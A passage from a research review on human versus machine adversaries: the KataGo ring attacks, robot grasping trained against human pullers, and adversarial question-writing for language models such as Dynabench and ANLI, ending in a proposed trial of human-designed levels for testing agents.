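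These starting positions are much like human-made levels. Some were meant to teach KataGo the "flying dagger", an opening so complicated that programs often misplayed it. According to the notes, the new networks might be slightly weaker against earlier ones, because they had to learn shapes that seldom come up in self-play. In a separate project, described in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo trained on a famous Go problem, and many of its games began from lines people had worked out as possible solutions.

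Patches like these require someone to know about the weakness first. Wang and colleagues looked for unknown weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program to beat it, so they searched over opponents rather than levels. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and faced stronger versions of KataGo as its own play improved.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained another attacker. The new attacker built a small group, lured KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often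 detected the danger only one move before the capture.

KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 128 visits it is stronger than any human. Their attacker won 97% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. Yet a beginner on the research team beat the attacker, which ranked as a novice on a public Go server. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

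Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo for three years, since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness. They had not known about it themselves, though someone else may have noticed that programs misjudge rings. Most people used KataGo to practice or analyze games rather than to look for ways to beat it.

Wu offers an explanation in comments on an online essay, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network passes information only between neighboring points, layer by layer. It may count a group's liberties by having each stone add its own to the total from its neighbor and pass the sum along. In a ring, the total can travel all the way around and include the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties might seem to have ten. Wu estimates that large rings in any danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Like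 the mazes with the cheese away from the corner, they were probably too rare for ordinary training to remove the weakness.

### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied records of the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

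Pelrine could adapt the attack better than the program that discovered it. Against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which it had never trained against, the attacking program won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games, partly because it still predicted its opponent's replies as if it were playing KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, though Wang and colleagues don't say how many attempts he needed. Other people have since understood the weakness well enough to exploit it in ELF OpenGo and two more programs that the attacking program had also never trained against.

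One researcher's drawing of a board inspired the project. A program then found the ring attack, and people worked out why it succeeds and used it against other programs. Because the program made the decisive discovery, this case is a poor example of people finding what a machine missed. It also gives little reason to think that people could not have found such an attack, since nobody had asked a group of strong players to look for one.

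### Patches and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu spent several hours choosing positions from the attacker's games, including near-identical groups with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then began from these positions. Five months later, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

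Online players also found new arrangements of rings that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. So once people knew about the weakness, they could find more examples without a specially trained attacker.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses for KataGo. The first was KataGo's existing training on hand-picked positions. The second was nine rounds of training, each against an attacker that had learned to beat the previous version. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which doesn't have to pass information across the board from one neighboring point to the next. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

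| Defense | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Different ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
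| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks exploit rings, except the "gift" attack. The rings look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the particular rings in its training without learning the general rule, much as the Angry Birds agents learned individual templates but not the skill behind them. The defenses still made attacks harder. The separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

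The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation, since a network without KataGo's neighbor-to-neighbor design has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead. An agent that only faces opponents that play as it does gets little training on positions that neither of them would create.

The "gift" attack exploits a separate weakness. KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from taking one back. This can revive a dead group of the attacker's stones.

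Pelrine also tried to learn the later attacks, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, mentions some of his failures. He made more than 20 attempts with the December 2023 ring before he won at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits after two failures. He won with the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. If only the wins were listed, all three attacks would look about equally easy for a person.

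It is unclear whether the weakness still exists. KataGo was still being trained in May 2026, according to its release notes, but a limited search up to December 2026 found no published attack on a network newer than that of May 2024. Wu had by then stopped calling such programs superhuman without qualification. Scientific American quotes him as saying they are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

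### Pulling objects from a robot's grip

The Dota 2 and Go cases don't compare people with a machine adversary under the same conditions. An experiment with a simulated robot arm comes closer, although it measures how much the robot learned rather than how many weaknesses each adversary found.

Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, trained a robot to grasp objects while a machine adversary tried to make it fail. It then grasped 82% of new objects, compared with 68% for a robot trained without an adversary. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, replaced the machine adversary with people. After the robot picked up an object, the participant pressed a key to pull the object in one of six directions, always with the same force. The robot received less reward if it dropped the object, so it learned to prefer firm grips.

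Twenty-five people took part, five for each of five objects, for about ten minutes each. Duan and colleagues told them to make the robot fail but didn't mention that it was learning from them. For comparison, they also trained the robot both against a simulated adversary (a network that learned which pulls succeed) and with no adversary. They then tested each trained robot on 50 grasps, each followed by a pull in a random direction. The table shows how often each robot still held the object, with the human column averaged over each object's five participants.

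| Object | Human adversary | Simulated adversary | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 40% | 38% | 4% |
| T-shape | 47% | 54% | 34% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Round nut | 46% | 50% | 40% |
| Stick | 67% | 54% | 18% |
| Average | 47% | 47% | 26% |

Training against a person worked significantly better than training without an adversary, but its results did not differ significantly from those of training against the simulated adversary. Duan and colleagues had expected people to be better adversaries than the simulation because people can see an object's shape and guess which pull will dislodge it.

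That knowledge seems to have helped only with the stick. A weak grip on the bottle fails whichever way someone pulls, so the direction matters little. Several grips on the stick fail only if someone pulls along its length. People could see this, while the simulated adversary wasted many attempts on other directions. The human average might have been higher if every participant had followed the instructions. At least one began to help the robot by avoiding the pulls that were difficult for it.

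The test used random pulls, so it doesn't show whether robots trained against people would better resist a person trying to make them fail.

In a harder version, the object, its position and its angle changed with every attempt, and one of the researchers acted as the adversary for 200 attempts. The robot then kept hold of the object after a random pull in 34% of tests, compared with 22% for a robot trained for as long against the simulated adversary. An expert may be a more useful adversary than a machine when there is more to learn and little time for trial and error. But only one person, who knew the system well, played the adversary, and Duan and colleagues report only one trained robot for each kind of adversary.

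## Human adversaries in question answering and other language tasks

The robot-arm experiment involved 26 human adversaries, whereas in language research hundreds of people have written well over 100,000 examples to fool models. This work inspired the proposal to have people design levels for agents. In adversarial data collection, as researchers call the method, people write examples that a given model gets wrong but other people can answer. Testing a model on one question is simpler than testing an agent that acts for hundreds of steps. But the language studies measured how often an attempt succeeds and how many apparent failures are due to bad questions, which the studies of levels mostly did not.

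### From a passage to a confirmed failure

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid people to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each writer typed a question and highlighted its answer in the paragraph. A model then picked its own answer from the same paragraph.

One paragraph is about varmint hunting, the killing of animals that people regard as pests. It lists common varmints, including coyotes, crows and foxes. According to the paragraph, wolves once counted as varmints but are now protected, and Louisiana pays a bounty for killing nutria, a type of rodent. The attempts below are invented but follow the procedure.

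1. The writer asks, "For which rodent does Louisiana pay a bounty?" and highlights "nutria". The model also answers "nutria", probably because the question repeats three words that stand near the answer.
2. The writer avoids the paragraph's wording and asks, "Which animal in the dog family may varmint hunters no longer shoot?" The answer is "wolves", but the model picks "coyotes".
3. Three other people read the paragraph and the question without seeing the writer's answer. If at least one of them answers "wolves", the question counts as answerable.

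To decide whether the model's answer is right, a program compares its words with the writer's. If P is the share of the model's words that are in the writer's answer, and R is the share of the writer's words that are in the model's, the program calculates

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

If the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F₁ is 0.8. The model wins if F₁ is above 0.4, so it wins here. "Coyotes" and "wolves" have no words in common, so F₁ is zero and the writer wins.

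*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) summarizes such contests by the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that other people confirm, divided by the number of examples written. For example, if the model answers 200 of 1,000 questions incorrectly and checkers confirm 120 of those errors, the rate is 12%. This is the closest measure in language research to h, the chance that a human-made level exposes a weakness, although it counts failures rather than weaknesses.

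### How often people succeeded

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the procedure for natural language inference, in which a model reads a short text and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One text describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field during a game while the crowd chanted its name. A writer added the statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement is definitely correct, but the model chose "neither".

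Nie and colleagues ran three rounds and trained a stronger model after each one. The first model was BERT, a neural network trained on a large amount of text, and the later ones were versions of its successor, RoBERTa. Writers had up to five attempts per text in the first round and up to ten in the later rounds.

| Round | Model | Examples | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average attempts | Minutes per confirmed error |
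|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 47,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 102,859 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4.7 |

The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. Its confirmed error rate on Wikipedia texts alone was 6.9%, so the retrained models were somewhat harder to fool. A confirmed error took 4.7 minutes on average across the three rounds, almost exactly as long as drawing an escape-room level.

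In each round, the model disagreed with the writer but the checkers did not back the writer up in 9% to 11% of all examples, even as the models improved. These unconfirmed cases made up 38% of the apparent errors in the first round and about half in the later ones. If writers kept making mistakes at this rate against a model that was almost never wrong, nearly all the apparent errors would be bad examples, so checking matters more as models get better.

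In *Beat the AI*, people wrote questions to fool three question-answering models. They succeeded 59% of the time against BiDAF, an older and weaker design, but only 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. For each model, Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions that fooled it. Human checkers could answer 88% of the questions that had fooled BiDAF, but only 83% of those that had fooled RoBERTa. Even among the answerable questions, those that fooled stronger models were harder for people. The writers had apparently beaten the stronger models partly by asking questions that are also difficult for humans.

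Researchers at Facebook and several universities launched Dynabench, a public website that used the procedure for four tasks. The table lists the totals from 2021.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

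The 33.2% rate that Kiela and colleagues report for natural language inference is puzzling, because nearly all of those examples come from the three rounds by Nie and colleagues, who report an overall rate of 9.5%. The fourth round had added only about 1,000 examples, and even if every one had been a confirmed error, the combined rate would be about 10%. Kiela and colleagues must have calculated their rate differently, but they don't explain how. They also warn against comparing rates across tasks, because the models and interfaces differ. For hate speech, they also hired and trained analysts instead of paying casual workers online.

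MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, later took over the platform. The rates above are for models from 2021 or earlier, which are far weaker than current ones.

### Quirks and shared weaknesses

A question can fool a model because of chance variation in the model's training. To measure how often this happens, Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same three models on the same data, changing only the random seed. The original models had answered none of the collected test questions correctly. The retrained models gave exactly the right answer to 12% of the questions that had fooled BiDAF, 19% of those that had fooled BERT and 16% of those that had fooled RoBERTa. These questions had exploited quirks of a single training run, but most of the others fooled the retrained models too.

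Different models also share many weaknesses. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa averaged an F₁ of 22% on questions that had fooled it. Training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa raised this to 41%, and training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, a weaker model, raised it to 40%. People who attack a weak model can therefore find failures that are nearly as useful for improving a strong one. Ruderman and colleagues similarly found that mazes that defeat one agent often defeat others.

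Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't rely on one copy's quirks. Training on the second round's examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on that round's test from 19% to 44%, where guessing would score 33%. But the retrained copies scored only 20% on the third round's test. A low score was guaranteed because every example in that test had fooled one of the copies, so the score doesn't show whether the writers had found new weaknesses or put the old ones in new sentences.

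### Ordinary questions expose nearly as many failures

None of these collections shows whether it helps to see the model's answers, because all the question writers could see them. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this by randomly assigning writers to fool BERT, to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model present. The 741 writers worked from a shared pool of 10,000 passages and wrote five questions for each passage they saw. Everyone received the same base pay, and people in the first two groups could double it by fooling the model every time. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

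The researchers then took the passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT, and drew equal numbers of questions at random from the BERT group and the ordinary group. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 29.6% of the questions written to fool it and 32.5% of the ordinary ones. For RoBERTa, the figures were 28.6% and 32.7%. Writers who saw BERT's answers and were paid for its mistakes caused hardly more failures than writers who had never seen the model. The choice of passages should have favored the first group, because it included only passages on which one of them had fooled BERT.

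BERT gave exactly the right answer to 73% of questions like those it had trained on. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from having new people write new questions, whether or not they were trying to fool a model. The escape-room experiment had no comparable group of designers asked to make ordinary levels.

The comparison is limited because an answer with one extra word does not count as exact, so some of the failures on both sides are trivial, although average F₁ gives a similar result (45% and 49%). The writers also had only five questions per passage and a bonus of 15 cents for each success. People with more time, or a better understanding of how BERT works, might have gained more from watching it.

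The writers who watched BERT changed what they asked. Of 1,130 questions that fooled it, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in a matching sample of ordinary questions and 103 in a random sample of all the same writers' questions, successful or not. The writers had probably noticed that BERT was good with dates and turned to other subjects. Some people broke the rules to win. For example, they asked for a number one less than the largest in the passage, although the instructions ruled out questions about the text itself.

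### Training on the questions that worked

Kaushik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether adversarial questions make better training data. They compared three sets of 11,300 questions, all about the same passages. The first set contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions written to fool it, whether or not they succeeded, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

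| Test questions | Trained on successful adversarial questions | Trained on any adversarial questions | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled RoBERTa (*Beat the AI*) | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Fooled BERT (*Beat the AI*) | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| Fooled BiDAF (*Beat the AI*) | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
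| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on test questions that people had also written to fool a model, such as those in DROP, but mostly worsened results on other tests. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside test sets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones, and by more than 10 percentage points on six of these.

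The random sample usually worked better than the questions that had fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool the model may matter more than succeeding. Writers' mistakes could also contribute to this result, because checkers looked at only about a fifth of the questions. If a writer highlighted the wrong answer, a model that answered correctly would appear to fail, so such mistakes would be more common among the questions that seemed to fool the model.

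Mixing ordinary questions into adversarial training data reduces the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Bartolo and colleagues found that RoBERTa's F₁ on SQuAD, a standard question-answering test, was 83% after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but 72% after training on 10,000 questions that had fooled RoBERTa. When they added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, RoBERTa's F₁ on SQuAD was 86.5%, about the same as without them, and it did much better on the adversarial tests.

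### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions in a single round, so the writers never faced a model that had learned from its mistakes. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds to test whether more rounds change the result. To keep this affordable, it used only ten paragraphs. People wrote statements about them, and a model had to decide whether each statement definitely followed from the paragraph.

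One group of writers saw no model. Another faced a fixed version of RoBERTa, and a third faced a version that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, 550 per round. At least three other people checked each statement, and about 7,000 per group passed.

For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs. They removed 21 that too few people had labeled correctly. The writers did not see any model's answers, which makes the test fairer than one made of adversarial examples, since that could favor models trained on them.

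Statements written without a model were the best training data for the first four rounds but the worst by round 20. By then, the model trained on the third group's statements reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the first group's, which implies about 79% for the latter. The model trained on statements written against the fixed model scored in between, and all the differences were statistically significant. People averaged 93.2%.

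Comparing the fixed and retrained models is useful because both groups of writers saw a model's answers and had the same incentive. The fixed model was about as easy to fool at the end as at the start, so writers could keep using whatever worked. The retrained model became harder to fool, and people wrote more complex sentences against it from round to round. One of the last sentences, about the scientist Michael Faraday's family, was "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts". This follows from the paragraph, but the model got it wrong.

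An adversarial statement cost about twice as much to collect and check as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial statements better value in the long run, because adding more ordinary ones eventually stopped improving accuracy. The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, another language model, which nobody had attacked. ALBERT scored 83.1% when trained on the statements written without a model, 84.6% when trained on those written against the fixed model and 85.8% when trained on those written against the retrained one.

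The benefit did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two standard tests with other texts, all three versions of RoBERTa did about as well as before this training. With roughly 700 training statements per paragraph, the writers may have covered most of what could be asked about those paragraphs without teaching the model much about general inference.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In both, a small amount of adversarial data was worse than the same amount of ordinary data, and neither found a general benefit on unrelated texts. Wallace and colleagues also found that continuing to collect adversarial data can help on the texts that people keep attacking.

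### A test made of one model's mistakes

Researchers often use adversarial examples to compare models, but the comparison may be unfair to the model that people attacked when writing the examples. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, trained 18 models on ordinary inference examples and tested them on the adversarial ones that Nie and colleagues had collected. On the second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, and only the largest did better. RoBERTa, the model that people had attacked in those rounds, scored clearly worse than guessing. This evidence is limited because BERT and RoBERTa were the only tested models that people had attacked.

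Phang and colleagues were able to study an automatic adversary, a program called AFLite, more thoroughly. AFLite starts from examples written by people. It trains many simple classifiers on different random parts of the data, using features computed by the model under attack, and discards the examples that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until it finds few examples to discard.

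On MNLI, a collection of inference examples that people wrote without a model present, most of the models scored between 80% and 90%. After AFLite filtered the collection using features from the strongest model, none scored above 45%. So an ordinary collection can already contain enough difficult examples to bring every model close to the accuracy of guessing. Like human adversaries, the filtering affected the targeted model most, usually lowering it several places in the ranking of all 18.

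Many of the examples that AFLite kept may be bad. Five people originally labeled each example, and they agreed less often on those it kept. The stronger the model used for filtering, the lower the agreement. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. *No Regrets* reports a similar problem with impossible levels.

AFLite can only select examples from an existing dataset, while a human writer can invent kinds of questions that the dataset lacks. Phang and colleagues did not test people and AFLite against the same model with the same budget, so their results don't show how much inventing new questions helps.

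### Whether model-fooling examples represent the task

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If people collect 1,000 questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on them and B scores about 90%, though neither model is better. A developer could therefore top the rankings with a model that makes as many mistakes as A but on different questions.

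They also argue that such a test leaves out whatever the attacked model already does well. If A is good with dates, writers stop asking about dates, and a later model that is bad with them may still score highly. Few of the questions that fooled BERT were "when" questions, which suggests that this happens.

Kiela and colleagues concede that unnatural data is "a real risk", but defend the approach by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average when a mistake would be serious. They propose attacking several different models at once, and testing new models on all the earlier rounds and on good ordinary tests as well as the latest round. For sentiment analysis, they also had some writers edit sentences from real reviews instead of inventing their own, and the edited sentences were more varied.

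These measures would make rankings fairer, though a test built from the mistakes of five models still measures little of the skills that all five have. The objection matters less if the goal is only to find where one model fails. Collecting only failures does no harm then, as long as the questions are fair. But, as with human-made levels, the results don't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

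Bowman and Dahl suggest a different use for human adversaries: occasional competitions, held alongside regular ordinary tests, to measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Nie and colleagues report one such measure, the minutes taken per confirmed error. The results would still depend on who the writers are and how hard they try, so the same people would have to attack every system.

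### A theoretical limit on repeated rounds

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked what repeated rounds could achieve if everyone did their job almost perfectly. In their model, developers can always train a classifier with an error rate of at most a small number ε on the current data. People then find every kind of example it gets wrong. The next round's data is an equal mixture of the original data and the mistakes from each earlier round, and the final answer is a majority vote of all the classifiers.

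Three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a multiple of ε², because a vote of three classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them make the same mistake. The first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of the original data. Its mistakes make up half of the second round's data, so the second classifier can get at most a share 2ε of them wrong. The two therefore make the same mistake on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the original data. Similar calculations for the other two pairs give 3ε² and 6ε², so the vote is wrong on at most 11ε² of the original data, or 0.11% if ε is 1%.

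More rounds don't guarantee much further progress. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can stay at ε²/8 or above however many rounds there are. They attribute this to forgetting. After 19 rounds of collecting mistakes, each round's examples make up a twentieth of the data. If the target error ε is 5%, a new classifier can misclassify every example from one earlier round and still meet the target. A more complicated scheme, in which three sets of three rounds build on each other, reduces the error to a multiple of ε³.

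Bad labels make the failures that people find less useful for training. Suppose 2% of the examples have random yes-or-no labels. Any classifier will get about half of these wrong, or 1% of all examples. If it also makes genuine mistakes on another 1%, then half of the failures that people find are meaningless, and training on them doesn't improve the next classifier. Shirali and colleagues prove that when random labels are more common than ε, they can become a substantial share of the training data. Real projects try to prevent this by having other people check each example.

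The ε²/8 result describes a worst case, so the researchers simulated the process to see how often progress stalls in practice. They took images and inference examples that one model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In place of human adversaries, a program gave more weight to every example the latest classifier got wrong. In both simulations, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, however many rounds they ran.

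Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial data helped only after the fourth round. The two results are compatible, because the theory assumes that people find all of a model's mistakes at once and that there is always enough data. Real writers find a few hundred mistakes per round, and each round also adds new training examples. The models in Wallace and colleagues' study were still wrong on more than 15% of the test statements after 20 rounds, so they may have been far from where the theoretical limit applies.

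## Running the Dynabench procedure with levels instead of questions

Nobody appears to have collected levels designed to make an agent fail on the scale of the language studies, but most steps of the procedure have an obvious equivalent for levels. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Dynabench in which a researcher sets up a new task by writing a short file. The file specifies what people enter, what the model returns and how the program decides whether the model was right. The researcher can also set how many checkers have to agree and start new rounds with new models.

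| With questions | With levels | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes a question | A person draws a level | A level takes about ten times as long |
| Other people agree on the answer | A person records a solution | The person may see more than the agent does |
| The model answers wrongly | The agent fails | The agent acts partly at random |
| Researchers retrain the model on the questions | Researchers retrain the agent on the levels | A level doesn't tell the agent what it should have done |

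The first difference is that levels take longer to make than questions. Kaushik and colleagues found in pilot studies that writers needed two to three minutes for five questions, or about half a minute each. An escape-room level took 4.8 minutes.

Levels suit the procedure better than questions in that they are easier to check. A program can detect whether the agent reached the goal, so nobody has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. A recorded solution also proves that the level can be completed, whereas several people checking a question can all misread it.

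### Solvable for a person, but not for the agent

A recorded solution doesn't prove that the agent could have known what to do. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but require different turns at the junction. The correct turn earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1. A person who sees the whole map can record a solution to each maze, but if both mazes are equally common, every agent policy that picks a side averages zero.

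Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the part of the regret that no policy can remove "irreducible". Irreducible regret would also spoil later rounds of training. In Beukman and colleagues' example, a generator that maximizes regret keeps selecting the two T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, over ordinary mazes where it could still improve.

The step limit causes a similar problem. Suppose a level has a 60-step solution, but also three dead ends that each take 150 steps to explore. The designer knows the way and finishes in 60 steps. An agent that tries all three dead ends first needs 510 steps, more than the 500 that Bamford and colleagues allowed.

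A fairer check is to have several people who have never seen the level play it with the agent's view and step limit. A single player would have a one-in-two chance of getting through a T-maze by luck. If several players fail at the same blind choice, the level mostly tests luck. Players also remember which corridors they have tried, which an agent without memory can't do, so the researchers have to decide beforehand whether a lack of memory counts as a weakness.

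The agent's own results can't replace this check. *EnvHarness* (2026) has a language model alter environments for other agents, and the model's instructions list two signs that an earlier change made the task impossible: most attempts ran out of time, or the agent never succeeded and its failures involved the actions available to it. The toy maze with the pocket would produce the first sign even though it is solvable.

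### How many failed attempts make a failure

When someone presses play in GriddlyJS, the program samples the agent's actions from its policy, so two attempts at the same level can end differently. If the agent solves a level 90% of the time, a designer who presses play ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure, and could report the level as one that defeats the agent even though the agent usually solves it.

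A stricter rule would count a level only if the agent fails at least eight of ten attempts. An agent that solves the level half the time would fail that often in only 5.5% of such tests. But if a designer tries 20 levels of this kind, there is still a 68% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Repeating the test with ten fresh attempts on every level that passes, much as *No Regrets* does with its worst levels, would remove nearly all those that passed by luck.

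The researchers could instead remove the agent's randomness by making it always take its most probable action. But this changes the agent being tested, which might now get stuck in a loop that an occasional random step would have broken.

### Harder levels that reveal nothing new

A designer can also lower the solve rate just by making a level longer. If the agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps, it survives a 50-step level 61% of the time and a 200-step level 13% of the time. The longer level produces many more failures, but they all come from the same weakness.

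*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) addresses this problem in question answering with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In one common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(b − d))),

where b is the skill of the person or program, d is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong answerers from weak ones.

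The formula predicts how often an agent should solve a new level, which can be compared with how often it does. Suppose a typical player's skill, estimated from ordinary levels, is 1 and the agent's is 2. If a is 1 and the new level's difficulty, estimated from human results, is 0, the player should solve it 73% of the time and the agent 88%. If the agent solves it only 10% of the time, the level's general difficulty doesn't explain the failures, as it would if people mostly failed too.

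*How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) uses the same theory to define a good adversarial question as one that is difficult and distinguishes well between answerers. A level that every agent fails may be difficult, but it doesn't distinguish between the agents.

### Training on levels the agent never solves

An adversarial question comes with its answer, so the model can learn from it directly. An agent, however, learns from a level only by earning reward there. If it always fails and the level offers no smaller rewards along the way, it gets no information about what to do differently. The levels that expose a weakness most clearly may therefore be the least useful for ordinary training.

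The recorded solutions could help here. Bamford and colleagues suggest training agents to imitate recorded play. Researchers could also start the agent near the end of a recorded solution and move the starting point back as it improves. With either method, the agent would learn partly from demonstrations, and any improvement might come more from them than from the choice of levels.

Drawing enough levels is also an obstacle, because training can take thousands and people would need hundreds of hours to draw them. A round would realistically add a few hundred, perhaps with a program making variations of each. Researchers should then compare the retrained agent with one trained for just as long on additional random levels, since extra training alone may help.

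### Controls to take over from the language studies

The most important control is a group of people who design ordinary levels. Questions written without a model caused almost as many failures as questions written to fool one, and the same could be true of levels. All the designers could start from the same random levels, just as Kaushik and colleagues gave all their writers the same passages. They also suggest giving writers existing questions to edit, to stop them from drifting toward whatever fools the model fastest. Editing levels would also show which change made the agent fail.

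Researchers should also test the levels on agents that the designers never saw. Phang and colleagues found that adversarial test sets in language were hardest for the model that people had attacked, and an agent may similarly fail a level only because of a quirk in its training run.

Finally, the adversarial levels need a representative test set beside them, because Bowman and Dahl's objection that a collection of failures shows little about how well a system usually does applies here too. A representative set is harder to define for levels than for questions, because there is no natural supply of mazes to sample from, as there is of questions people ask. Random levels from the training generator and levels from the ordinary-design group would be a reasonable substitute. For a robot, recorded scenes from the place where it works would be better.

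### A proposed trial

The following trial is this reference's own proposal. It compares five ways of making levels for the same trained agent.

| Who or what makes the levels | Information about the agent |
|---|---|
| People who see the agent | Replays and results for each level they try |
| People who do not see the agent | None |
| Random generator | None |
| Adaptive generator | Results for each level it tries |
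| Language model | Results and written summaries of the failures |

The researchers would assign people to the two human groups at random and give them the same training in the game. The difference between the groups' results would show how much watching the agent helps people. Comparing the adaptive generator and the language model with the people who watch the agent would show whether people use this feedback better than programs do.

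Everyone would have to work with the same objects and rules, because a rule change alone can make an agent fail. *Fly, Fail, Fix* (2025) used a trained agent to test versions of a game. It found that minor changes to the physics, such as the strength of gravity, often ruined the agent's play, though people could still play the game.

The adaptive generator should be built to find failures, like the search that found TiZero's mistakes. Many training methods avoid levels that the agent never solves, which would put the adaptive generator at a disadvantage. The language model has a precedent in *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), where a language model redesigns its own training environment after reading summaries of its failures. A model with 4 billion parameters did better at this than much larger commercial ones, so the choice of designer could matter a lot. However, the study measured how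 well training went, not how many weaknesses the designer found.

Each group would get the same budget for wages, computing and sorting failures. At $15 an hour, the rate Kaushik and colleagues paid, 93 levels would cost about $112 in wages. If an hour of computing costs $2 and the simulator runs 1,000 episodes a second, the same amount could test about 200 million levels from the random generator. By the 3/p rule, that is enough to expose a weakness that appears on one level in 67 million. Sorting has to count toward the cost because, if the agent failed on even 1% of those levels, there would be two million failures to sort.

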